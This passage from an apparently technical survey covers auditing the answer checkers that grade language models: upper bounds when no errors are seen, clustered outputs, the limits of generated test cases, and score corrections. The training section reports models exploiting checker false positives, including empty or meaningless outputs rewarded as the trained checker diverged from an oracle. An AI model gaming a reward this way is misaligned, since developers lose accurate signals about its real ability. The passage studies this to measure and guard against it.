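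Setting a and b to 1 treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any data are seen. The 95% Bayesian upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which equals the exact confidence bound for n + 1 cases with no errors. For Xin's 573 rewrites, the Bayesian and exact bounds both round to 0.52%.

This agreement depends on that particular prior, and the choice of prior matters much more than usual when the data contain no errors. Statisticians also use a = b = 0.5 to represent little prior information, which lowers the bound for the 573 rewrites to about 0.33%. Winkler and colleagues show that with ten cases and no errors, equal values of a and b between 0 and 1 can give any bound from almost 0% to 23.8%. All of these priors give a 50% chance that the error rate is above 50%, which few people would believe about a working checker.

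Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend using real prior knowledge. In their example, a new contrast agent for medical scans caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, and the old agent had caused them in about 15 of every 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. They chose a prior whose mean was the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and which gave a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. Updating this prior with the 167 results gave an upper bound of 0.11%, about one sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

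That reduction needs more justification than the example gives. The fitted prior has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96, so it carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients. But because a is so small, the prior puts most of its probability very close to zero. It implies a more than 70% chance that the new agent's risk is below 1 in 100,000, although the old agent's was 150 in 100,000. Someone could agree with both stated judgements and still reject that implication.

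An audit of an answer checker's previous version can provide a reasonable prior if the code has hardly changed. It is a poor guide if the developers have rewritten the comparison step, since the new code can have new faults. Readers can judge the prior's effect if the auditor also reports the exact bound.

Winkler and colleagues' stronger argument is about using the bound in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for the genetic disorder. Smith and colleagues calculated the probability that she had it, assuming that the test would detect every true case:

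| False-positive rate used | Probability that Casey had the disorder |
|---|---|
| 0, the observed rate | 100% |
| 3/13,000, the rule of three | 1.7% |
| 1/14,000, the posterior mean | 5.3% |

Using the upper bound is cautious about the test's accuracy but risky for the baby, because it makes the disorder look less likely. Smith and colleagues prefer the posterior mean, which is the probability that the next healthy baby will test positive. The posterior mean still depends on their prior mean of 1 in 1,000. Two other priors they tried gave posterior means of 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 30,000, which put the probability that Casey had the disorder at about 0.9% and 11%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey did not have it.

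The same calculation applies to answer checkers when correct answers are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's programs is correct, the tests accept every correct program, and an audit finds that they accept none of 300 wrong ones. That result is compatible with an FPR of 0%, which would make every accepted program correct, and also with an FPR of 1%, at which an accepted program has only about a 9% chance of being correct.

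### When cases are not independent

So far, the n cases have been independent. If the 300 wrong outputs are instead about eight answers to each of 38 questions, they carry less information than answers to 300 different questions would.

The usual correction divides n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of outputs per question and r is the correlation between the checker's errors on the same question. If r is 0, the outputs are independent, and if r is 1, the eight outputs count as one. With m = 8 and r = 0.53:

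design effect = 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71

effective number of cases = 300 / 4.71 ≈ 64

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.7% instead of 1.0%. The exact formula gives 4.6%.

Gupta and Joshi took the correlation of 0.53 from another preprint by Xin, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026). Xin had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B write eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics questions and checked them with rule-based matchers. The correlation had a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56 and varied with the form of the answer, from about 0 for answers with units to 0.69 for square roots.

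Differences in question difficulty may explain some of the correlation, but clustering reduces the information in the sample whatever its cause. The more serious problem is that Xin calculated the correlation from the matchers' verdicts and the reference answers, without using the human correctness labels collected for another part of the study. Without such labels, false negatives are hard to tell from correct rejections, so 0.53 may partly measure how often the model gets all eight answers wrong. It is also unclear whether false positives cluster as much as false negatives do.

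An auditor who finds no errors can't replace the correlation of 0.53 with an estimate from the same data. The correlation formula compares the variation between questions with the variation within them. If every case is error-free, both are zero and the result is 0/0. Other standard methods for clustered data fail too. Miller's clustered standard error is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for similar paraphrases by resampling whole questions, but every resample of error-free data is also error-free.

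The auditor therefore has to borrow a value of r or show how the bound changes across several values. For 300 outputs with eight per question, the exact formula gives:

| Correlation r | Effective cases | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.09 (Xin's figure for trailing whitespace) | 184 | 1.6% |
| 0.53 (all forms together) | 64 | 4.6% |
| 0.69 (square roots) | 51 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 37.5 | 7.7% |

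The last row is the safest choice when there is no good estimate of r, because it is equivalent to counting questions instead of outputs. The intermediate rows are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no errors. For example, if the checker's error rates on different questions follow a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.53 gives a bound of about 3.1% instead of 4.6%.

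Clustering can also be severe even when each output answers a different question. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so its questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Generated cases can have even more in common. In Xin's first audit, many rewrites came from the same reference answer, and many others involved the same change. A line of code that removes a full stop from one fraction will probably remove it from thousands of others. The audit's Wilson intervals are calculated as if each rewrite were an independent case, so they are probably too narrow.

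Pooling the verdicts of several checkers doesn't help either. None of Xin's four checkers made an error on the 573 rewrites, but a bound based on all 2,292 verdicts would not apply to any one checker, and the checkers may make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine language-model judges in a panel were wrong at the same time on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one.

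How much repeated outputs help also depends on whether the claim is about the questions tested or new ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) reports that, for repeated runs of coding tests, an interval that treated all runs as independent was about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. The paper also shows that some claims about zero have almost no useful upper bound, because a model that never solves a problem in the observed runs may still have a small chance of solving it. For the same reason, an audit can put an upper bound on how often a checker accepts wrong answers, but it can't show that there are few questions on which the checker could ever accept one.

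### How many cases a claim needs

An auditor can use the exact formula in reverse to plan a test. To support a claim that the FPR is at most c with 95% confidence, the checker must reject at least this many independent wrong answers without an error:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − c)

| Claimed maximum FPR | Wrong answers needed | Total outputs if 95% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
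| 0.5% | 598 | 11,960 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

The last column shows the average number of outputs an auditor would have to collect and label. Clustering raises these numbers. With eight outputs per question and a correlation of 0.53, the number of wrong answers needed rises from 299 to about 1,410.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that the exact formula also works at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and claiming a false-positive rate of at most 1% requires testing the checker on 459 wrong answers and having it accept none.

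These sample sizes are minimums, and a good checker can easily fail such a test. If the true FPR is 0.5%, the claim that it is at most 1% is correct, but the checker has only about a 22% chance of rejecting all 299 wrong answers. A larger test with 473 wrong answers supports the same claim even if the checker accepts one of them.

The auditor has to choose between these tests in advance. If the auditor starts with 299 cases and extends the test to 473 only after finding exactly one error, a checker with a true FPR of 1% has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from about 5% to 7.6%.

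### Many categories with no errors

Each category in an audit needs its own n. If a checker makes no false positives in 20 categories with 300 wrong answers each, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate in any one category is 1.0%. But we can't be 95% confident that all 20 rates are below 1.0%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and with 20 independent categories, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%.

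A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of categories. The chance that at least one bound fails can't be more than the sum of the separate chances, and 20 chances of 0.25% add up to 5%. The bound for every category becomes:

1 − 0.0025^(1/300) ≈ 2.0%

To claim a maximum of 1% for all 20 categories at once, the auditor would need 597 wrong answers in each, about twice as many as a claim about only one category requires. The correction works even if the checker's errors in different categories are related.

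Averaging the bounds errs in the other direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. The 20 separate bounds average 1.0%, but the pooled result of 0/6,000 gives an upper bound of 0.05% for the overall FPR if the categories are equally common in use. This is consistent with the higher bound for each category, because if one category had an FPR of 1% and the others had 0%, the overall rate would be 0.05%.

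### The sample behind the bound

Even after any correction for clustering, all of these bounds assume that the cases are a random sample of the outputs the claim is about. If an auditor randomly samples 300 of one model's wrong answers to school algebra questions, the 1.0% bound applies to that model's wrong answers to similar questions. It doesn't cover geometry, or a later model that makes different mistakes. Xin made the 573 rewrites by rule instead of sampling them from a model's outputs, so even if they were independent, the 0.52% bound would apply only to further rewrites made the same way.

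## Why zero errors on generated cases does not mean zero errors on all outputs

The cascade accepted every one of Xin's off-by-one answers when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. If the dataset had contained only references below 10,000, Xin would have found a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0/1,081, with a 95% upper bound of 0.28%. The calculation would have been correct but would have badly misled anyone who used the cascade on larger numbers.

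### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The cascade's numerical step has a relative tolerance of 0.0001, which means that it accepts an answer a for a reference g whenever:

|a − g| ≤ 0.0001 × |g|

Programmers allow a tolerance so that a rounded decimal such as 0.66667 can match 2/3. But the allowed difference grows with the reference answer g. For a reference of 500, it is 0.05, so the cascade rejects 501. For 10,000, it is exactly 1, so the cascade accepts 10,001. For 1,000,000, it is 100, so the cascade accepts 200 wrong whole numbers. The other three checkers in the audit rejected every off-by-one answer.

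The threshold of 10,000 depends on Xin's rule as well as on the cascade. If the rule had changed each answer by 5, the errors would have started at 50,000. With the same tolerance, the cascade can also accept wrong answers well below 10,000 when they aren't whole numbers, such as 2.5002 for a reference of 2.5. The finding of no errors below 10,000 therefore applies only to wrong answers generated by Xin's rule.

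The pooled FPR of 16.0% describes neither range, because it depends on how many large references the dataset contains. Xin gives a 95% interval of 14.1% to 18.1% for the pooled rate, but the interval only covers sampling error for this mixture of sizes.

Generated cases can also make a checker look worse than it is. When a model gets a large number wrong, it is often off by much more than 0.01%, and the cascade's numerical step would not accept such an answer. The cascade's FPR on a model's own mistakes with numbers above 10,000 is therefore probably well below 100%, but the generated cases are all off by one, so they don't measure how far below.

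### How much the untested outputs can add

An upper bound applies only to outputs like those tested, whereas "no errors" is a claim about every output, including those the generator would never make. The gap between the two has a simple upper limit. Let w be the share of wrong outputs in use that fall outside the generator's range, and let u be the upper bound on the FPR inside it. In the worst case, the checker accepts everything outside the range, so:

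FPR ≤ w + (1 − w) × u

For w = 5% and u = 0.28%, the limit is about 5.3%. The table compares Xin's 1,081 cases with a much larger test that also finds no errors.

| Share outside the range (w) | Limit after 1,081 cases | Limit after 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 0.38% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 20.0% |

Once w is a few percent, the auditor learns almost nothing from more cases of the same kind, and has to widen the generator's range or sample outputs it doesn't cover.

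The worst case is plausible, because the cascade accepted every off-by-one answer outside the lower range. Even inside the range, u is a valid bound only if the outputs in use resemble the generated cases. Xin's rule produced only whole numbers, but a model's wrong answers below 10,000 include decimals, so those decimals belong in w.

w is a share of wrong outputs for the FPR and a share of correct outputs for the false-negative rate (FNR). These shares can differ a lot. For example, if a model gets most of its matrix answers wrong, matrices may be much more common among its wrong outputs than among its correct ones.

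### What would establish zero

Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he discussed an exception in the same essay for functions with a finite set of inputs, since a tester can try them all.

Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Pairing each possible reference answer with each possible submitted answer gives a million pairs, and a computer can run a simple numerical comparison on all of them. If the comparison accepts no unequal pair, its false-positive rate on these pairs is exactly zero, not an estimate from a sample.

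The other way to establish zero false positives is to prove it. For the cascade's numerical step on AIME answers, two different whole numbers differ by at least 1, and the allowed difference for numbers up to 999 is less than 0.1, so the step can't accept a wrong whole number. This proof makes the million tests unnecessary, but it applies only when the answers are whole numbers and the allowed difference is less than 1.

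Both results apply only to comparing two numbers that the checker has already read correctly. The full checker must first extract a number from a model's text, which can take endlessly many forms. If it extracts the wrong number, it can still produce a false positive.

A proof that a program is correct also depends on the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. Gupta and Joshi explain this limitation in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Lean's kernel, its core checking program, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. They cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, which reported 4,833 findings. Some formal statements were vacuous, so a model could score without solving anything, and others were impossible to prove. Similarly, an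 answer checker whose code has been proved correct could still accept 12/36 when the question asks for lowest terms, if the specification requires only that the two answers be equal.

A zero FPR isn't worth much without the FNR beside it either. A checker that rejects everything provably has no false positives.

### Residual risk

*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for software that has passed all its random tests. The formulas combine the test results with prior assumptions about the probability of failure and with information about the input distribution, which describes how often each input occurs. They don't require all inputs to be equally likely.

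A simplified Bayesian calculation shows why the input distribution matters. Suppose that 5% of the wrong answers reaching the cascade have references of 10,000 or more, and that all 1,081 error-free tests used smaller references. If the auditor's prior treats every error rate as equally likely in each range, the expected FPR is 0.09% in the tested range and still 50% in the untested one. The weighted average is 2.6%, almost all of it from the prior for the larger numbers, which no test covered.

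Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, objected to predicting a program's future behaviour from a "supposed" operational distribution. The objection applies to answer checkers, since nobody knows what next year's models will write. Hamlet's alternative theory gives the number of test points needed to guarantee correctness with a given probability, but such a guarantee is weaker than a proof.

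More recent work deals with fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs and runs the software on them to find bugs. *Statistical Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (2018) concerns the probability that the next input reveals a vulnerability when the first n have revealed none. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, call this probability the residual risk. According to *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, some residual risk always remains, however long a fuzzing campaign runs without finding an error.

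Researchers can't measure the residual risk directly without knowing which inputs trigger the undiscovered bugs. Instead, they estimate the probability that the next input will run code that no earlier input has run, and treat it as an upper bound on the risk. The Good–Turing method estimates this probability by counting the pieces of code that exactly one test has reached and dividing by the number of tests. Many pieces reached only once suggest that many more remain unreached. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies this method to fuzzing campaigns that have found no bugs.

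Lee and Böhme show how the Good–Turing estimate can go wrong. In their made-up example, 99 runs leave four pieces of code seen only once, for an estimate of 0.04. The hundredth run enters a long branch, which raises the count to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. Their method instead counts the runs that contain something seen only once, so a run with a thousand new pieces of code counts once. Three of the 100 runs qualify, for an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was one-fifth that of Good–Turing.

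An auditor could adapt this idea to estimate w. Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 of a model's outputs, sorts them by the form of the answer, and finds 20 forms that appear only once. The next output has roughly a 2% chance of having a form not in the sample.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the categories used. Categories based on which lines of code run would have missed the cascade's fault, because the same comparison runs for 500 and for 10,000. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. But a generator could reach the cascade's faulty line thousands of times without exposing the fault.

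These methods also assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution. In greybox fuzzing, the fuzzer uses the code coverage of earlier inputs to choose later ones, so the chance of finding a bug changes over time. A similar problem arises for answer checkers when developers replace or keep training the model that writes the answers.

### Harder questions and stronger models

Error rates can vary widely even among ordinary outputs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tested checkers on 8,000 labelled responses to questions from four mathematics training datasets, with 1,000 questions and 2,000 responses per dataset. The responses came from two models that write short solutions and two that write long chains of reasoning. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer, so "correct" here means that the response matches the reference.

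To test the labels, two people independently judged 1,000 responses, 200 of them from an additional dataset of general-science questions. Cohen's kappa for their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The F1 score (the F-measure described earlier) was 0.98.

The table gives the recall (the share of correct answers accepted) of three rule-based checkers on responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four models.

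| Dataset | VERL checker | Qwen-Math checker | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepscaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

On the four mathematics datasets, precision was above 99% except for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1 (98.8%). But the VERL checker, which mostly matches strings, rejected 8% of correct answers on MATH, 22% on Skywork-OR1 and 65% on the science questions. An audit on MATH alone would have greatly underestimated its false-negative rate on Skywork-OR1 and the science questions.

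Label errors could explain part of the smallest of these error rates, but not an FNR of 65%.

The FNR also rose with the strength of the model. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% for the two reasoning models, much lower than for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve, whose answers the rules often misjudge. In that case, the overall FNR can rise without the checker treating any particular answer differently. Suppose a weak model correctly answers 800 questions with simple answers, and the checker rejects 4% of them. A stronger model solves the same 800 questions and another 200 with complicated answers, of which the checker rejects 24%. The checker now rejects 80 of 1,000 correct answers, so its overall FNR is 8%.

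### From 0.68 to 0.17

Stronger models can also make false positives more common. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker's true-negative rate, which is 1 − FPR, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 "as the generator gets stronger". The passage is about training, so a reader could easily take this to mean that one model improved while its checker rejected a smaller share of its wrong answers.

The primary source is *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which compared models without training any of them. Fifteen language models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. The two rates are for Qwen2.5-72B checking wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so a difference in the problems is unlikely to explain the drop.

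They concluded from case studies that the weaker models made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. The stronger models might miss a case early on but then reason consistently from that mistake, which made the wrong solution neat and convincing. A separate language model rated the solutions, and its ratings showed fewer surface-level errors as the models got stronger.

This pair of figures may exaggerate the general effect. The checker and the stronger model are both Qwen models and could make some of the same mistakes, while the weaker model is a Llama. Concurrent research mentioned by Zhou and colleagues found checking especially effective when the two models come from different families. But Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend for nearly all of their checkers and in all three subject areas, so a shared family can't fully explain the trend.

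Whether the result carries over to checkers with an answer key is much less clear. A persuasive argument for 17 doesn't make 17 match a reference answer of 19. Without a key, the checker often has to solve the problem itself, and 39.1% of its false negatives on the hard problems came with a mistake in its own solution. Gupta and Joshi call the same shift "a hypothesis" for reference-based checkers. Recall also moved in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues' checkers recognised slightly more of the correct solutions from stronger models, while Math-Verify recognised fewer.

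*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) lets the probability of a false positive vary between wrong outputs instead of treating it as a constant for the checker. This matters when developers run a check twice. With an average FPR of 10%, only 1% of wrong outputs will pass both checks if each has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, but 10% will pass both if the checker always accepts the same ones. The paper concludes that researchers must measure how these probabilities are distributed across the errors of the model that the checker will be used on, not across synthetic errors or another model's.

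### Why training finds a checker's errors

Training reinforces any answer that beats its group's average reward, including a false positive. GRPO, a common training method, also divides the answer's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts one response out of eight, that response gets a score of 2.6. If it accepts four, each accepted response gets 1.0. GRPO therefore reinforces a lone false positive especially strongly on a question the model can't otherwise answer.

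Training also produces far more outputs than an audit examines. Suppose the checker accepts a kind of wrong answer that makes up one in 100,000 of the model's responses. A random audit of 8,000 responses has a 92% chance of containing none. Huang and colleagues trained with batches of 1,024 questions and eight responses to each, so 450 batches contain about 3.7 million responses. The checker would reward about 37 of these wrong answers even if training never made them more common.

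This probably explains one of their more surprising results. They fine-tuned a small language model as a checker and compared it with the original on responses that Math-Verify had not accepted. Fine-tuning raised average recall from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR, using either the original or the fine-tuned checker to review the answers that Math-Verify rejected.

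| Checker used in training | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 |
| Math-Verify, then the original model | 57.3 |
| Math-Verify, then the fine-tuned model | 55.6 |

The checker that did better on fixed responses was worse for training. After about 450 iterations, its rewards rose sharply, while the reward based on GPT-4o's judgement of the same outputs fell. The trained model had found mostly empty or meaningless outputs that the checker accepted by mistake, a weakness already seen in other model judges. Benchmark accuracy then collapsed. The 55.6 does not reflect this collapse because the table shows each run's best checkpoint.

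The runs are expensive and use one base model, so small differences between the scores may not mean much. The divergence is more convincing because it happened again on Skywork-OR1 after about 400 steps and on the science questions after about 200. On Skywork-OR1, training with the fine-tuned checker gave an average score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for Math-Verify alone.

Not every model-based checker failed this way. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. The original small model also wasn't exploited during training, although it had done badly against deliberate attempts to fool it. They suspect that Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, wasn't strong enough to exploit the checker's weaknesses. If so, a checker that works when training one model could still fail with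 a stronger one.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes cases where false positives were harmless. In a study by Zhang, weak tests for short Python programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps. A model can learn to exploit an error only if it produces outputs that trigger the error often enough for the reward to reinforce them. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the model did not learn to exploit a planted error that occurred only half the time.

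Training can also lower the FNR, since a model earns more reward if it writes answers in a form the checker accepts. Some models learned to put their answers in `\boxed{}` so that Math-Verify would accept them. By the end of training, the true FNR may therefore be lower than the one measured before training, and the true FPR may be higher.

Few studies have measured such changes directly. In one, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with rewards from a judge that marked answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. This share is a false discovery rate, so it could have grown partly because the model had fewer real improvements left to make, even if the judge's FPR stayed the same.

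### What generated cases are good for

Generated cases are still worth using. Xin's whole audit ran on five ordinary computing nodes without GPUs, and sound rewriting rules give exact labels with no extra work.

Generated cases also cover rare forms better than random samples do. A random sample of 1,000 answers from Xin's existing datasets would contain about one set or interval, while a generator can make hundreds. A programmer can also generate cases where errors seem likely, such as references just below and just above the size at which a tolerance reaches 1. A handful of those cases would have revealed the cascade's fault.

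Generated cases are most useful when a checker fails one, because a single accepted wrong answer proves that the checker has an error, while a thousand passes can't prove that it has none. The cascade accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, so it has an error even if no model ever writes that answer. The failed case also gives the programmer an exact error to reproduce and a test to rerun after the repair.

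A sensible audit uses generated cases to find faults and a random sample of real outputs to estimate error rates. If a generated case reveals a fault, the auditor can count how many outputs in the sample the fault affects. For the cascade, that means counting the wrong answers that lie within 0.01% of their reference. If there are none, the fault is still worth fixing but has had little effect on the scores so far.

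### Measuring on the model's own outputs

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey ends with a list of what researchers should report about a checker. The main item on error rates is the FPR and FNR, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Researchers may instead report 1 − FPR − FNR with an interval. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing false positives and false negatives separately, deliberately trying to fool any model-based checker, and reporting how often the checker gives an invalid response.

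Measuring a checker's FPR takes more labelling at the end of training than at the start, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong outputs. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains about 600 wrong ones at the start and 200 at the end. If the checker accepts none of them, the upper bound on its FPR is 0.5% at the start and 1.5% at the end. The evidence is therefore weakest at the end, when the model has had the longest to learn outputs that the checker wrongly accepts. The final sample would need to be about three times as large to give the same bound.

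Two measurements can't show when the rates changed. For that, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting an "oracle" reward, from a more trusted judge, alongside the training reward. Huang and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint, which let them place the break near iteration 450. Their oracle is also a language model, so people should still check a sample of its verdicts late in training, when the outputs are least like those on which GPT-4o agreed with the human judges.

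## Using the error rates to correct a reported score

An auditor who has measured a checker's false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR) can use them to estimate a model's true accuracy from the share of the model's answers that the checker accepted. The estimate can be badly wrong if the auditor calculated the rates with the wrong denominator or measured them on another model's answers.

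### From accepted answers to correct answers

Let a be the model's true accuracy and p the share of its outputs that the checker accepts. The accepted outputs are the correct ones that the checker didn't reject, plus the wrong ones that it let through:

p = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

Solving for a gives:

a = (p − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it is now known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose a checker with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 10% accepts 70% of a model's answers:

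a = (0.70 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.10) = 0.68 / 0.88 = 77.3%

The denominator, 1 − FPR − FNR, is called Youden's index, or J. Here J is 0.88, so each extra point of true accuracy raises the reported score by 0.88 points, which slightly shrinks the reported gap between any two models.

The correction can also lower a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw score is too high when true accuracy is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when it is above. That threshold is 16.7% for the checker in the example. For a judge with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, it is 75%, so the raw score is too high for most models and too low only for the best.

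### What a wrong input does

Putting the false omission rate of 38.5% from the TinyV study in place of the FNR gives:

(0.70 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.385) = 114%

An accuracy of 114% is impossible, so the mistake is visible unless the software caps values at 100%. With other false omission rates, the same mistake can give a believable result. The checker in the original table of 1,000 outputs has a false omission rate of 29%, and using that rate would raise the estimate from 77.3% to 98.6%.

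Using an upper bound as if it were a measured rate has a smaller effect here. If the checker accepted none of 50 wrong answers, the observed FPR is 0% and the upper bound is about 6%. Using 6% instead of 0% lowers the estimated accuracy from 77.8% to 76.2%. The change is small because most of this model's answers are correct, so the FPR applies to few of them. If the checker had accepted only 10% of the model's answers, the same change would have lowered the estimate from 11.1% to 4.8%. It is better to use the observed rate for the estimate and show the uncertainty in the interval.

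### When J is close to zero

Dividing by J also multiplies any error in p by 1/J. If p is one point too high, the corrected accuracy is 1.1 points too high when J is 0.88 and 5 points too high when J is 0.2. For the language-model judge that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500, the two error rates added up to at least 96.5%, so J was at most 0.035. Even at 0.035, a one-point error in p would move the corrected accuracy by 29 points.

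When J is exactly zero, the checker accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. The accepted share then equals the FPR whatever the model's accuracy, and the formula gives 0/0. Running the checker on more outputs can't help, because its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score has three sources of sampling error: the outputs being scored, the labelled wrong cases used to estimate the FPR, and the labelled correct cases used to estimate the FNR. If there are n, m₀ and m₁ of these, respectively, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

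[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / J²

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side. For 1,000 scored outputs, of which the checker accepts 70%:

| Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 70.0% ± 2.8 points |
| Corrected, treating both error rates as exact | 77.3% ± 3.2 points |
| Corrected, rates from 200 wrong and 800 correct cases | 77.3% ± 3.7 points |
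| Corrected, rates from 50 wrong and 50 correct cases | 77.3% ± 8.0 points |

With 100 labelled cases, scoring an unlimited number of outputs would narrow the last interval only to ±7.4 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-negative rate.

This formula, like the simple standard error of a single rate, fails when the auditor has seen no errors. Lee and colleagues therefore add pseudo-counts of one error and one correct verdict to each group of labelled cases, so that 0/50 becomes 1/52. Their interval makes a similar adjustment to p and shifts the centre slightly.

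They tested the interval in simulations with an FPR of 30%, an FNR of 10%, 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labelled cases. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 accuracies, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At all but a few accuracies, the interval around the raw score almost never did. The simulated judge had the same error rates in the labelled cases as in the scored ones, so these results don't show how well the corrected interval works when the rates differ.

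Lee and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' responses. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, treated the human votes as the truth, and estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the comparisons. Over 100 random splits, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

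### Which cases to label

For a fixed number of labels, an equal split between correct and wrong outputs is often wasteful. Lee and colleagues find that the interval is approximately shortest when:

m₀ = (1/p − 1) × √(FPR/FNR) × m₁

For the example checker, 200 labels should be split into about 168 for correct outputs and 32 for wrong ones. With an unlimited number of scored outputs, this split gives an interval of ±4.2 points, compared with ±5.2 for 100 of each. The formula needs rough error rates as inputs, so the suggested first step is a small pilot, for example with ten outputs of each kind.

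This split is a bad choice for anyone who also wants to know the FPR. A checker with a true FPR of 2% has about a 52% chance of accepting none of 32 wrong outputs, which would give an upper bound of 8.9% on the FPR. This uncertainty has little effect on the corrected score because the model makes few mistakes, but it matters to a developer worried about false positives in training.

An auditor could also estimate the model's accuracy from hand labels alone. With 200 random outputs from the model in the example, that gives an interval of ±5.8 points. Using the same 200 labels to correct the checker's verdicts on an unlimited number of outputs narrows the interval to ±4.3 points.

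If the checker is too inaccurate, the corrected score is less precise than one from hand labelling. When the FPR and FNR are equal, the results of Lee and colleagues imply that the correction can be more precise only if both rates are below about 14.6%. Just below that limit, it is more precise only when the accuracy being measured is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model responses.

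### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses labelled cases only to estimate the checker's error rates. If those cases are a random sample of the outputs being scored, they also give direct evidence of the model's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this evidence. It starts with the checker's score on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts the amount by which the checker overstated accuracy on the labelled sample.

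A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the checker's verdicts get:

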